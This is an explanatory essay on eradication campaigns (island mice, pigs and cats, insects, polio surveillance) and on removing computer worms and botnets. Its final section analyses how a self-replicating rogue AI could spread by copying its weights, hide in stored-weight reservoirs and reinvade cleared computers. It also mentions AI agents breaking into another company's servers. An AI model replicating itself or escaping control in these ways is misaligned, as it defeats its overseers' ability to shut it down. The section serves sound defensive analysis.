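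### Gough Island, 2021

House mice had reached Gough, a British island of 6,500 hectares in the South Atlantic, by 1888. They eat about two million seabird eggs and chicks a year. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) and its partners spent more than a decade preparing to remove the mice. Field trials showed that mice living in caves would come out to eat bait, that enough bait would stay on the cliffs, and that other animals would eat very little of it. Planners worried mainly about rain in the highlands.

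Helicopters baited the whole island in June 2021 and again in July. Twenty-three days after the first drop, nine people searched 157 one-metre squares in the lowlands and found no bait. After the second drop, about 85% of the lowland bait disappeared within five nights. Cameras had stopped detecting mice by then, so something else was eating the bait.

Samaniego and colleagues concluded that slugs, which people had accidentally brought to the island, had eaten most of the bait. One slug ate less than a twentieth of a pellet in five days, but by a rough estimate the lowlands had 13 slugs per square metre. The team used its spare bait for a third drop there, and slugs and other animals removed about 81% of it in four nights. The planners had worried about the highlands, but bait lasted about six times as long there as in the lowlands.

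ACAP, the international body that protects albatrosses and petrels, reports in *Why did the mouse eradication attempt on Gough Island fail?* that a camera filmed a mouse on the island in mid-November. Andrew Callender of the RSPB told BBC News that there were likely to be more, and further sightings confirmed this.

The evidence that the slugs caused the failure is incomplete. In 2023 another operation failed on Midway Atoll, near Hawaii, and specialists met in New Zealand to discuss both failures. In *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands*, Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues (2024) considered three explanations: mice could not get enough bait, mice would not eat enough of it, or the bait was too weak.

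They found some support for the first two. Invertebrates had eaten bait on both islands, and mice on both had learned to eat seabirds, so some mice may have preferred meat to cereal pellets. The evidence on weak bait was inconclusive. Both teams had broadly followed best practice, and nearly every mouse eradication in the previous 15 years had succeeded with similar bait.

Two failures could also be bad luck. New Zealand has succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts to eradicate mice, and at that success rate two given attempts would both fail about one time in 26. Springer and colleagues complain that teams have "planned for success" and collected too little data to explain a failure.

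### Why killing nearly every mouse was a failure

Seabirds bred very well on Gough after the baiting, according to the RSPB's *Phenomenal seabird breeding success on Gough Island*. The operation controlled the mice temporarily, but survivors can restore the population within a few years, as they did on Henderson.

After a failed eradication, the next attempt will cost about as much as the first. Nobody knows where all the survivors are, so helicopters will have to bait the whole island again, whether it has 50 mice or a million. Failure also makes donors less willing to pay for another attempt.

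Some researchers hope to avoid starting again by adding a second method that works when few animals are left. *The LAST Mile* simulates releasing genetically modified mice to supplement poison on a 125-hectare island. In principle, the released mice could find the remaining wild mice, just as sterile male flies find females.

### Insects, weeds and plant diseases

*Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2014) covers 672 programmes against insects and other arthropods from 1890 to 2010. Of these, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and 167 were unfinished or had an unknown outcome. The success rate is 78% if the last group is excluded and 59% if it is counted as failures.

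A programme's chance of success depended on the size of the infested area, how easy the species was to detect, how people first detected it, and what part of a plant or animal it fed on. The amount spent did not predict success, though only 141 programmes had usable cost figures. Managers spent most on the largest infestations, which are the hardest to remove, so the result does not mean that extra money would be wasted.

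Control tools designed for a particular group of insects also seemed to help. Many fruit flies, for example, respond to strong lures. *Eradication of tephritid fruit fly pest populations* reports that only about 7% of 211 programmes against fruit flies failed, and that none of the 85 against the Mediterranean fruit fly did.

Two of Tobin and colleagues' rules may make the arthropod results look too good. When it was unclear whether a pest had survived or returned, they generally treated it as gone after two or three generations without a detection, so a population that stayed hidden for longer would count as a success followed by a new invasion. They also included a few programmes that had aimed only to reduce a pest but happened to eliminate it, while leaving out programmes with the same aim that only reduced it.

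Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) found in *When are eradication campaigns successful?* that only 49% of 136 campaigns against invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases had succeeded, counting those still under way at the end of 2009 as failures. They tested whether success depended on how quickly the campaign started, how large the infestation was, how much the authorities knew and had prepared, and whether the campaign was on an island. Only the size of the infestation had a significant effect. Local campaigns had the highest success rate, and national ones had a rate of 32%.

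Later that year the group published a second analysis, *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, with 173 campaigns and 29 possible factors. An algorithm looked for the factors and cut-off points that best separated successes from failures. Campaigns in greenhouses succeeded 92% of the time. Outcomes also differed sharply by infested area:

- Below 4,905 hectares, 67% of campaigns succeeded. The rate was close to 90% where authorities also banned the movement of plants or equipment that might carry the pest.
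- Above 4,905 hectares, 33% succeeded. Starting within 11 months of noticing the problem raised the rate from 15% to 47%.

The 4,905-hectare cut-off is much less certain than it looks, because the infested area was missing for 73 of the 173 campaigns and the algorithm chose the value that best fitted the rest. When the researchers tested the model on campaigns that had not been used to build it, it correctly identified about two-thirds of the successes and two-thirds of the failures, where guessing would get half. The benefit of a fast start is less certain than the effect of size, because it did not appear in the first analysis.

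A study of Californian weeds by Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) also found that larger infestations were harder to eradicate. As Pluess and colleagues summarise it, eradication was usually possible below one hectare and very unlikely above 1,000 hectares with the resources such projects normally get. The screwworm campaign cleared a far larger area, but it had hundreds of millions of dollars and a method that reached the whole population.

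Even a small infestation on an island can be difficult to eradicate. Only four of 30 weed eradication projects in the Galápagos succeeded, although the plants had limited distributions. Seeds can survive in the soil for years, so a team that kills every visible plant has to keep coming back.

| Study | Targets | Attempts in the calculation | Success rate | Unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
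| Spatz and colleagues | Vertebrates on islands | 1,227 | 88% | Left out |
| Tobin and colleagues | Arthropods | 505 | 78% | Left out |
| Pluess and colleagues, first analysis | Invertebrates, weeds, plant diseases | 136 | 49% | Counted as failures |
| Pluess and colleagues, second analysis | Invertebrates, weeds, plant diseases | 173 | 51% | Counted as failures |

None of these studies could properly test the effects of money, leadership or public support, which seem to have mattered a great deal in the campaigns against malaria and polio. Pluess and colleagues asked managers how well the organisations in their campaigns had worked together. In 120 of 148 answers, managers said the coordination had worked well, and in only one did they say there had been none. This could mean that coordination is rarely a problem or that managers are poor judges of their own campaigns.

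The available data also cover too few campaigns to separate the effects of the many possible causes of success. Galera, Rudak and Wódkiewicz (2022), in *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant*, list 24 factors that earlier work had linked to the success of plant eradications, but the larger of Pluess and colleagues' datasets includes only 27 campaigns against plants.

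### Which attempts get into the databases

Managers choose where to attempt an eradication, and they have good reason to avoid islands where they expect to fail. They may never try on an island with a busy port, hostile residents and rats that can swim over from nearby land. Eight countries, most of them rich, made 80% of the attempts that Spatz and colleagues analysed. The 88% success rate applies to islands that managers thought they could clear, and the rate for all infested islands would probably be lower.

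Unreported failures would also lower the true success rate, to 79% if the database included every success but only half the failures, and to 65% if it included only a quarter of the failures. Spatz and colleagues acknowledge that people under-report failures but expect the effect to be small. The American ecologist Daniel Simberloff has argued that the bias can run the other way, because spectacular failures attract attention while small successes go unnoticed. That seems more plausible for a beetle eradicated from a nursery than for rats eradicated from a nature reserve, where the team has a reason to report success to its donors.

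Every target in the island database is also surrounded by sea. Pluess and colleagues found that eradication was no more successful on islands than at mainland sites, but this is weak evidence that isolation hardly matters. Their mainland sites included greenhouses and isolated fields, which have boundaries of their own, and their islands included the whole of New Zealand, so a pest in a French greenhouse may be more isolated than one in an orchard near Auckland.

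### What the 88% figure cannot predict

The database contains no attempts to eradicate populations that can spread freely across a continent, so the 88% success rate cannot be used to estimate the chance of eradicating one. The rate is also for individual attempts, and removing a species from many places at once is less likely to succeed. If managers have an independent 88% chance on each of ten islands, they have a 28% chance of clearing all ten at the first attempt. With 50 islands, the chance is less than 0.2%.

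Second attempts would help a great deal. If managers could make a second attempt wherever the first failed, with the same chance of success, they would clear all ten islands 86% of the time and all 50 islands 48% of the time. But an island where the first attempt failed is probably harder to clear than average. The islands already cleared would also have to stay clear in the meantime, and in Spatz and colleagues' data, rats returned after one in five successful eradications.

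## How a campaign decides that nothing is left

Most of the successes in those databases were recorded because a search found nothing. A team returns to an island two years after poisoning its rats, sees no droppings or tooth marks, and reports that the rats are gone. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a rat if any were there.

### What an empty search is worth

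Bayes' rule gives the probability that some of the target population survives after a search finds nothing. Let p be that probability before the search, and let s be the chance that the search would find survivors if there were any. The searchers find nothing either because nothing is left, which has probability 1 − p, or because they miss the survivors, which has probability p(1 − s). After an empty search, the probability that something survives is therefore p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p). After n empty searches, (1 − s)^n replaces (1 − s).

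Suppose managers think there is a 50% chance that rats survive on an island. The table gives the chance that rats are still there after repeated searches find none.

| Empty searches | Each search has a 30% chance of finding rats | Each search has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 37% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 11% |

The team would need 34 empty searches with the weaker method to be as confident as it would be after ten with the stronger one. That confidence also depends on the starting estimate. If managers had initially thought it 90% likely that rats had survived, ten empty searches with the stronger method would still leave a 20% chance that rats remained.

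The formula also assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the target. If the last rats live on a cliff that nobody can climb, searching ten times gives no more evidence of eradication than searching once.

### Polio without paralysis

Only about one in 200 unvaccinated people infected with type 1 polio is paralysed, so a chain of 100 infections has a 61% chance of paralysing nobody. Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of poliomyelitis*, used computer simulations to estimate how long the virus could circulate unseen. In a population of 200,000, the chance that silent infections remained could be as high as 38% after two years without a paralytic case. It took more than three years without a case to be 95% certain that the virus was gone. Even after five years, the chance of silent transmission could be between 0.1% and 1%.

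The polio programme drew on this result when it set its first criteria for certifying countries. But the simulations assumed that doctors report every paralysed child. A later modelling paper, *Dynamics affecting the risk of silent circulation*, suggests that waning immunity could also let the virus spread silently for more than three years.

Nigeria had found no wild polio since July 2014 when WHO took it off the list of endemic countries in September 2015. But in July 2016, wild polio paralysed children in the north-eastern state of Borno. Genetic analysis found only a weak link to a virus last detected in the region years before, which suggested that the virus had been spreading undetected for a long time rather than being newly imported.

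*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model that used data up to March 2015 and estimated an 84% probability that Nigeria was free of wild polio. The model also estimated a better than 99% chance that, if the virus was still there, a case would turn up by the end of 2015. The virus was still there, but no case turned up by then, so the model had greatly overestimated how well doctors and laboratories could find it.

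Nightingale and colleagues used records from each of Nigeria's 774 districts to estimate the chance of detecting poliovirus. For surveillance to catch an infection through paralysis, the child must become paralysed, someone must report it, health workers must collect usable stool samples, and a laboratory must find the virus. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives a detection rate of about one infection in 230 at best. They estimated that national surveillance had only a 5 to 9% chance each month of detecting virus that persisted at a low level in one district.

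Researchers started from an even chance that wild poliovirus survived in Nigeria. They calculated an 85% probability that the country was free of it after 23 months without a detection. Bayes' rule gives almost the same answer if surviving virus had a constant 7.5% chance of being detected each month. The researchers' estimate had reached 98% by August 2020, when Africa's certification commission declared wild polio eliminated.

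An 85% estimate leaves a 15% chance of being wrong, so the Borno cases do not contradict it. Two periods in one country are too few to show that the method is well calibrated. The result depends heavily on what counts as "free". Nightingale and colleagues required infection to be below one in 100,000 in every district. With a limit of one in 10,000, the model would have given a very high probability that Nigeria was free by mid-2015, when it was not yet free.

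The usual measures of surveillance quality did not reveal the gap in Borno. Health agencies want at least two reports of sudden limb weakness from causes other than polio per 100,000 children each year, as a sign that doctors are looking for cases. Most Nigerian districts reported more than ten times that many. But conflict had cut off parts of Borno, and the reported rates covered only the families whom health workers could reach.

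A blind spot like this limits how confident anyone can be that the virus is gone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the virus survives and, if it does, a 20% chance that it is somewhere surveillance cannot reach. Anywhere else, surveillance has a 10% chance of detecting it each month. After three years without a detection, the probability that the virus survives is 18%, compared with 2% if there were no blind spot. It would never fall below about 17%, however long the agencies waited.

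### What sewage adds

Infected people shed poliovirus whether or not they are paralysed, so laboratories can find silent infections by testing sewage. For July 2016, Nightingale and colleagues estimated that the probability that poliovirus was absent was 75% based on reports of paralysis alone, 65% based on sewage tests alone, and 85% based on both.

Sewage sampling added so little because, in an average month, only about 3% of a district's population lived within five kilometres of a sampling site. In districts where sites covered more than a tenth of the population, sampling had a 96% chance on average of detecting the virus, but the average across all districts was 2.6%. Nigeria then added many sites, and by mid-2018 sewage sampling provided better evidence than monitoring for paralysis.

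Sampling at treatment works would cover more people, but households connected to formal sewers tend to be richer and less likely to have polio. Sewage sampling also matters more as countries adopt the injected vaccine, because a larger share of infections is then silent.

Case counts can be misleading. By mid-August 2026, Pakistan had far fewer cases of wild polio than Afghanistan but 118 positive sewage samples to Afghanistan's 58, according to Khaama Press (2026), an Afghan news agency. Pakistan may test more sewage, so the samples cannot show which country had more infections, but they do show that the virus was far from gone in Pakistan.

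### The last pigs on Santa Cruz Island

Santa Cruz, an island of about 24,600 hectares off California, had more than 5,000 feral pigs when professional hunters arrived in 2005. *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end (2007)* describes how, once the hunters could find no more pigs, managers did not know whether none were left or the remaining ones had become better at escaping detection.

The hunters, from the New Zealand company Prohunt, had planned for this. The company considered an "educated" population, one skilled in avoiding hunters, the greatest threat to success, according to Macdonald and Walker's *A New Approach for Ungulate Eradication* (2008). Fences divided the island into five zones. Hunters trapped pigs first, then shot them from helicopters, and then hunted on foot, an order meant to keep the surviving pigs unaware of the danger. They also kept radio-collared "sentinel" pigs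 on the island to help reveal any others, and shot the last sentinel in January 2007.

The ecologist David Ramsey and his colleagues used the hunting records to estimate the probability that every pig was gone. If hunters cover the same ground repeatedly and record their effort and kills, analysts can use the decline in kills to estimate how likely a given amount of effort is to find a pig. They can then use that figure in Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that no pigs remain. The results also helped managers decide where to search further, and they certified the island pig-free 22 months after hunting began. The project cost $5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*.

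Waiting can strengthen the evidence that nothing is left, because any survivors breed and become easier to find. Ten rats that double in number every three months become about 2,500 after two years, but ten pigs increasing by 86% a year become only about 35. South Australia therefore combined waiting with targeted searches on Kangaroo Island, which is 18 times the size of Santa Cruz. ConservationBytes' *World’s largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (2026), whose author advised the programme, reports that the state declared the island free of pigs in June 2026, after searchers had found no sign of one for two years. Waiting is less informative for polio, because continued vaccination can keep the remaining infections rare without ending them.

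### Survivors are the ones the method misses

A detection rate measured early in a campaign usually overstates the rate at the end. Suppose an island has 1,000 animals. Each sweep by hunters catches half of the 950 ordinary animals but only 5% of the 50 elusive ones, which may live in thick scrub or have learned to avoid people. The first sweep catches 48% of all the animals. If every sweep caught 48%, one or two animals would be left after ten sweeps. Instead, about 31 are left, nearly all elusive, and the next sweep will catch only about 6% of them.

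Overestimating the detection rate also makes managers too confident that no animals remain after a final search. If they start from an even chance that one animal remains and assume a 48% detection rate per sweep, five empty sweeps reduce that chance to 4%. If the animal is elusive and the true rate is 5%, the chance is still 44%.

In Borno, conflict kept out both the vaccinators and the health workers who would have noticed a case. The conditions that protect a target from a campaign often hide it too, so a search that finds nothing is the weakest evidence of eradication in the places where the target is most likely to survive.

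Managers can reduce the problem by searching with a different method from the one they used to kill. On San Nicolas, another Californian island, trappers removed most of the feral cats. The team then used tracking dogs and spotlight hunting for what *Feral cat eradication in the presence of endemic San Nicolas Island foxes (2018)* calls the "more-difficult individuals".

*Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California* (Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues, 2010) applied the Santa Cruz method to the island's cats. After 57 removals, the model estimated that one to four cats remained, most likely one. Automatic cameras found two, and the team removed both. This was a modest test of the model, because one of the two had been photographed before the analysis.

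Ramsey and colleagues warn that their estimate for searches on foot for tracks and droppings may be too optimistic, because the team stopped those searches before the last cats were gone. Dogs, however, might detect a single remaining cat better than estimated, because they worked mainly while cats were common, and the scent of many cats and more than 500 foxes may have confused them. Ramsey and colleagues recommend using every method until the end of a campaign. They also suggest releasing marked, sterilised animals to see how many the searchers find, much as James Russell's team did with its one radio-collared rat.

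### When to stop looking

Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, argue that nobody can be completely sure a weed is gone, because searchers miss plants and seeds survive in the soil. They recommend that managers stop when another survey would cost more than it is expected to save, rather than at a fixed level of confidence such as 95% or 99%, which they consider arbitrary.

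In the earlier example, there was an even chance that rats survived. Suppose each search costs $10,000, and wrongly declaring success costs $1.4 million because the campaign has to start again. Another search is worthwhile if the chance that rats remain, times the chance of finding them, times $1.4 million, is more than $10,000. With a 30% chance of detection, managers should stop after 11 empty searches, when the chance of survivors is 2%. With a 10% chance of detection, they should stop after about 25, when the chance of survivors is still 7%. A poor search method therefore justifies more searches, but also stopping with less confidence that the rats are gone, because each further search is less likely to find any that remain.

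Regan and colleagues applied their method to a campaign against bitterweed, *Helenium amarum*, and found that its managers had been cautious about when to stop. The method needs an estimate of how detectable the species is, which is often hard to get. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* replaces that estimate with the pattern of past sightings. Suppose people saw a plant ten times in five years and then not at all for the next five. If the plant were still there and equally easy to find, the chance of this pattern would be about one in 1,000. But a campaign makes its target scarcer, so sightings would become rarer even if some plants survived.

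The $1.4 million was the estimated cost of repeating the whole San Nicolas project. Ramsey and colleagues calculated that 427 camera-nights without a cat would give 99% confidence that none were left, but that 1,196 would minimise the expected cost, because a camera-night cost only $1.70. The team ran 3,294 and walked 270 kilometres looking for tracks and droppings. This cost about $26,000, less than 2% of the cost of starting again. Searching too little would have raised the expected cost much more steeply than searching too much, so the extra effort was sensible.

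When a campaign stops too early, people also stop looking, so survivors can spread before anyone notices. Nightingale and colleagues think that declaring polio eradicated too soon could set the campaign back by decades, because countries would stop using the oral vaccine while the virus was still circulating.

Continuing a campaign indefinitely is an inexpensive precaution on a small island, but elsewhere it can tie up a lot of staff and money in places that may have been clear for years. With polio, delay in stopping also means more paralysed children, because the oral vaccine itself historically paralysed an estimated 300 to 500 people a year worldwide, not counting cases from the outbreaks that vaccine-derived virus can start.

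## Attempts to clear computer worms and botnets

Infected computers sometimes keep trying to contact their operator, so anyone who takes over the address they contact can count them. Pig hunters and polio teams lack this advantage.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled by one operator, who sends them commands and new code. Some botnets grow through worms and others through infected email attachments. Worms and botnets are the closest existing analogue to an AI that replicates.

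### How Conficker's operators lost control of it

In October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that let attackers take over a Windows computer without its user doing anything. The Conficker worm, which exploited the flaw, appeared four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker also turned off Windows updates and antivirus programs on the machines it infected, which made it harder to remove.

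Every machine infected with the Conficker worm generated the same new list of 250 web addresses each day and tried to contact them for instructions. The operators needed to register only one of them, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the bodies that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. The group worked out the lists in advance and directed many of the addresses to its own servers, known as sinkholes, which logged every machine that connected.

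In early 2009 Conficker's operators released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, up from 250. If defenders overlooked one address in a million, they would miss about one every 11 years at the old rate and 18 a year at the new one. The operators moved nearly a million machines to the new version and used some of them to sell fake antivirus software, but they lost control of most of the others. The Conficker Working Group considered this loss of control its biggest success, and its biggest failure was not getting the infected machines cleaned.

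### A million machines, six years later

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the Conficker worm's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period, although the botnet's operators had abandoned them years before.

Conficker kept spreading without its operators, and infections in most countries peaked only around the end of 2010. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, by about 23% in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. At 37% a year, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. The logs record internet addresses, which can change from day to day, so the rates of decline are more reliable than the totals.

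At the peak, infections ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to more than 1% in others. After allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, Asghari and colleagues could explain 78% of the remaining variation with two factors:

- Countries with high rates of software piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear that an update will disable the copy.
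- Countries with low scores on an index of digital development had peaks about 2.2 times as high as countries with high scores.

Seven countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and offered help removing the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries than elsewhere, but with so few countries the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Some providers may also have ignored Conficker because nobody controlled it any more.

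Two North American providers that did warn their customers said some ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of the Windows versions it could infect, so its victims were apparently slower than average to replace their computers. As with the last pigs or cats on an island, the remaining infections were mostly the ones the usual methods did not reach. Surveillance was good enough for defenders to see most of the infected machines every day, but they had no way to make the owners clean them.

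The machines still infected with Conficker were a risk even without its operators, because the weaknesses that had let it in could also let in other malware. About 15% of the internet addresses with infections from GameoverZeus, a more recent botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. The figure was 6% when counting only same-day matches.

### Emotet's return

Emotet spread mainly through email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected machines to other criminals. The US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes a network of several hundred servers that controlled them.

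In January 2021 police from several countries took over Emotet's servers and replaced the malware on them with their own file. Infected machines downloaded the file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the operators. In April the police used the file to uninstall Emotet, according to Vumetric's *Emotet stages a comeback via Trickbot and spam* (2021). They had removed Emotet without having to contact each computer's owner, which nobody had managed with Conficker. They later deleted the malware of another botnet, Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

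In *Emotet Returns*, Duncan (2021) reports seeing no new Emotet activity from the weeks after the January takedown until 15 November 2021, when infected emails began to appear again. According to ThreatDown's *TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead*, somebody had installed a new version of Emotet on machines that already belonged to another botnet, TrickBot. Microsoft had claimed to have taken down TrickBot in October 2020, but it was active again by July 2021, according to SiliconANGLE (2021).

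The German security company G DATA (2021) concluded that the old Emotet botnet had apparently been destroyed for good and that the new one used TrickBot's infrastructure. In an island eradication campaign, this would count as a successful clearance followed by reinvasion. Police had cleared the infected machines, but somebody still had the code and another way to distribute it.

### WannaCry and one domain name

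WannaCry was a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. On 12 May 2017 it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and disrupted hospitals across England, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months earlier.

On the afternoon of 12 May 2017, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the WannaCry worm tried to contact a domain name nobody owned, and he registered it. He had registered several thousand such names in the previous year to track botnets. WannaCry shut itself down whenever it could reach the domain, so registering the name stopped the worm. Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech, explains in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he did not know this would happen. He suspects that the worm's programmers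 were trying to detect security researchers' test systems, some of which answer requests to any address, even one that does not exist.

The WannaCry outbreak lasted about seven hours. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that it caused about $1 billion in damage. They think a worst-case version of WannaCry, or of the NotPetya worm that followed it, could have caused around $100 billion.

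Registering the domain did not clean or patch any computers. Over the next four months, English health authorities identified 92 more organisations whose computers had contacted the domain, although some may have done so as part of their security work. The New Statesman (2020) reported that attackers also tried to knock the domain's server offline. Hutchins warned that anyone could remove the check from the code and release the worm again.

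Modified versions of WannaCry did spread. In August 2019 the security company Sophos blocked 4.3 million attempts by infected computers to pass on some version of the worm. Samples that bypassed the domain check accounted for 98% of detections, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). One machine can make many attempts, so these figures do not measure how many computers were infected.

Almost all the versions of WannaCry that Sophos found were broken and could not encrypt files. The kill-switch domain stopped copies that checked it, and users soon noticed copies that locked their files, so versions that did neither had the best chance of lasting. Malaria parasites that standard tests miss have spread for a similar reason. The broken versions gave some protection, because working versions skip machines that already have a copy. TechTarget reports that the researchers warned against treating this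 as a vaccine.

### Disabling coordination and removing members

Defenders can stop a botnet's machines from coordinating by blocking its addresses or seizing its servers. This usually prevents the operators from using the botnet for theft or attacks, but each machine stays infected until someone removes the software or replaces the machine.

Whether a botnet shrinks after its operators lose control of it depends on whether its copies can spread without instructions. Emotet's operators had to keep sending out infected emails, so losing their servers stopped most of its spread. Conficker's copies could find new victims by themselves, and their number grew for well over a year after the operators had lost control of most of them. Rats and viruses have no coordination to disable. A fire ant colony is closer to Emotet, because it dies out once its queens are dead.

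Disabling coordination is therefore often a form of control. Someone has to keep the WannaCry domain registered and its server running, or any remaining copies of the original worm could start encrypting files again. Defenders against Conficker had to block new addresses every day. Control was a reasonable choice because both tasks took much less work than visiting a million owners and prevented a great deal of harm.

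### Networks with hubs

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed another reason why computer infections persist. They examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most strains disappeared within two months, but the survivors typically lasted six to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Each surviving strain infected only a tiny share of computers. In standard models, an infection persists at such a low level only if R0 is barely above 1, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were true of every survivor.

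The model describes an infection by its spreading rate, λ (lambda), the rate at which it passes along one link between two machines divided by the rate at which machines are cured. Cured machines can catch it again. If every machine has six links, R0 is about 6λ, so the infection persists only when λ is above 1/6.

Real networks often have a few hubs with far more links than average. A hub is more likely to catch an infection and passes it to more machines, so its effect grows with the square of its number of links. The threshold for λ is the average number of links per machine divided by the average of the squares of those numbers. If 99% of machines have four links and 1% have 400, the average is about eight and the average square is about 1,600, so the threshold is about 1/200. If every machine had eight links, the threshold would be 1/8.

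In a "scale-free" network, the largest hubs keep getting larger as the network grows. The average squared number of links per machine then grows without limit, and the threshold spreading rate falls to zero. In an infinitely large network of this kind, an infection can persist at any spreading rate, but at low rates it infects very few machines. For a network with an average of six links per machine, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani approximate the share infected as 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate.

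| Spreading rate, λ | Six links for every machine | Scale-free network, six links on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Dies out | 7% infected |
| 0.05 | Dies out | 0.25% infected |
| 0.03 | Dies out | 0.003% infected |

Despite this result, a campaign that only slowed an infection could eradicate it, because real networks are finite and their largest hubs have a limited number of links. In the network in the table, the threshold is roughly 2/(3 ln N) for N machines, or 0.048 for a million machines and 0.032 for a billion. An infection with a λ of 0.03 would die out in both. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani acknowledge that an infection can survive forever only in an infinite network, although in their simulations infections lasted longer in larger networks.

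Protecting the hubs also restores a substantial threshold. In the example with 400-link hubs, protecting that 1% of machines raises the threshold from about 1/200 to 1/2, while protecting a random 1% barely changes it. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey of the field, cites a model in which immunising 20% of the hubs was enough to prevent infection. Defenders have to know which machines are the hubs, but a busy mail server is easier to identify than the people mosquitoes bite most.

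The theory fits viruses that spread by email or shared disks, because these follow the links between people. It is less relevant to Conficker and WannaCry, which also tried internet addresses at random and so could reach any exposed machine directly. The many owners who never cleaned their computers are enough to explain why Conficker persisted, even without hubs.

### Why internet-wide worms became rarer

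Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of computers. Halstead and Righetti attribute the later decline to better security and note that states have carried out the major attacks of recent years. According to The Rendon Group, experts in 2008 saw the flaw that Conficker exploited as the first Windows flaw in several years that a worm could use to spread.

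Patches and safer default settings shrink the susceptible population, as vaccination does. Microsoft began turning on the Windows firewall by default in 2004, which blocked many unsolicited connections. If 30% of computers lack a patch and firewalls shield 80% of those, 6% of all computers are exposed. If automatic updates then reduce the unpatched share to 5%, the exposed share falls to 1%.

That alone may not bring R below 1, because worms can try so many addresses. Suppose an infected machine tries ten addresses a second and someone cleans it after a day. It will have tried 864,000 addresses, so if one in 10,000 belongs to an exposed machine, it infects about 86 others. To bring R below 1, defenders would have to leave fewer than about 5,000 exposed machines among the internet's roughly four billion IPv4 addresses. Partial patching makes an outbreak smaller and slower, but preventing one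 usually means fixing the flaw almost everywhere or keeping machines from accepting the worm's connections. Motives may also have changed, since criminals who rent out hijacked computers have little reason to release a worm that everyone notices.

Asghari and colleagues consider automatic updates among the strongest tools available and think pirated copies of Windows should get them too. Such updates do not depend on an owner reading a warning, and a computer running pirated software can still infect the computers of paying customers.

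AI could make worms more common again by helping less skilled attackers find the rare flaws that worms need. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked about 20 cybersecurity experts and forecasters how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to exploit such flaws. The sample was small, and AI systems have become much better at exploiting such flaws since the survey. In 2026 researchers also demonstrated an AI-driven worm in a laboratory (discussed by readers of the blog Schneier on Security, 2026). Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws first, but a patch protects only the machines that receive it.

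## Whether humans could remove a replicating rogue AI

The Conficker worm could run on almost any unpatched Windows computer. A large AI model needs far more memory and processing power, so a rogue AI would have fewer computers to copy itself to, but unlike Conficker, it could plan. Nobody has yet tried to remove a rogue AI that had spread widely, so the evidence comes from analysis, crisis exercises, tests of AI models, and an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents broke into another company's servers.

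### Copies, computers and stored weights

Most of the terms used for eradication campaigns have a counterpart for AI.

| Term | Meaning for a rogue AI |
|---|---|
| Host | A computer able to run the model |
| Effective reproduction number (R) | The average number of new copies that each copy starts before someone shuts it down |
| Generation time | The time between a copy starting and the copies it launches starting |
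| Reservoir | Stored weights, or hardware that nobody inspects |
| Surveillance | The search for running copies and stored weights |
| Containment | Cutting a copy off from other computers before it can start more |
| Reinvasion | The AI's return to cleared computers from stored weights or from copies elsewhere |

The generation time could be short. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Getting access to a suitable computer would probably take longer. R applies less well because it is an average, which is a poor measure of the risk that one copy gains control of a data centre and starts a thousand others at once.

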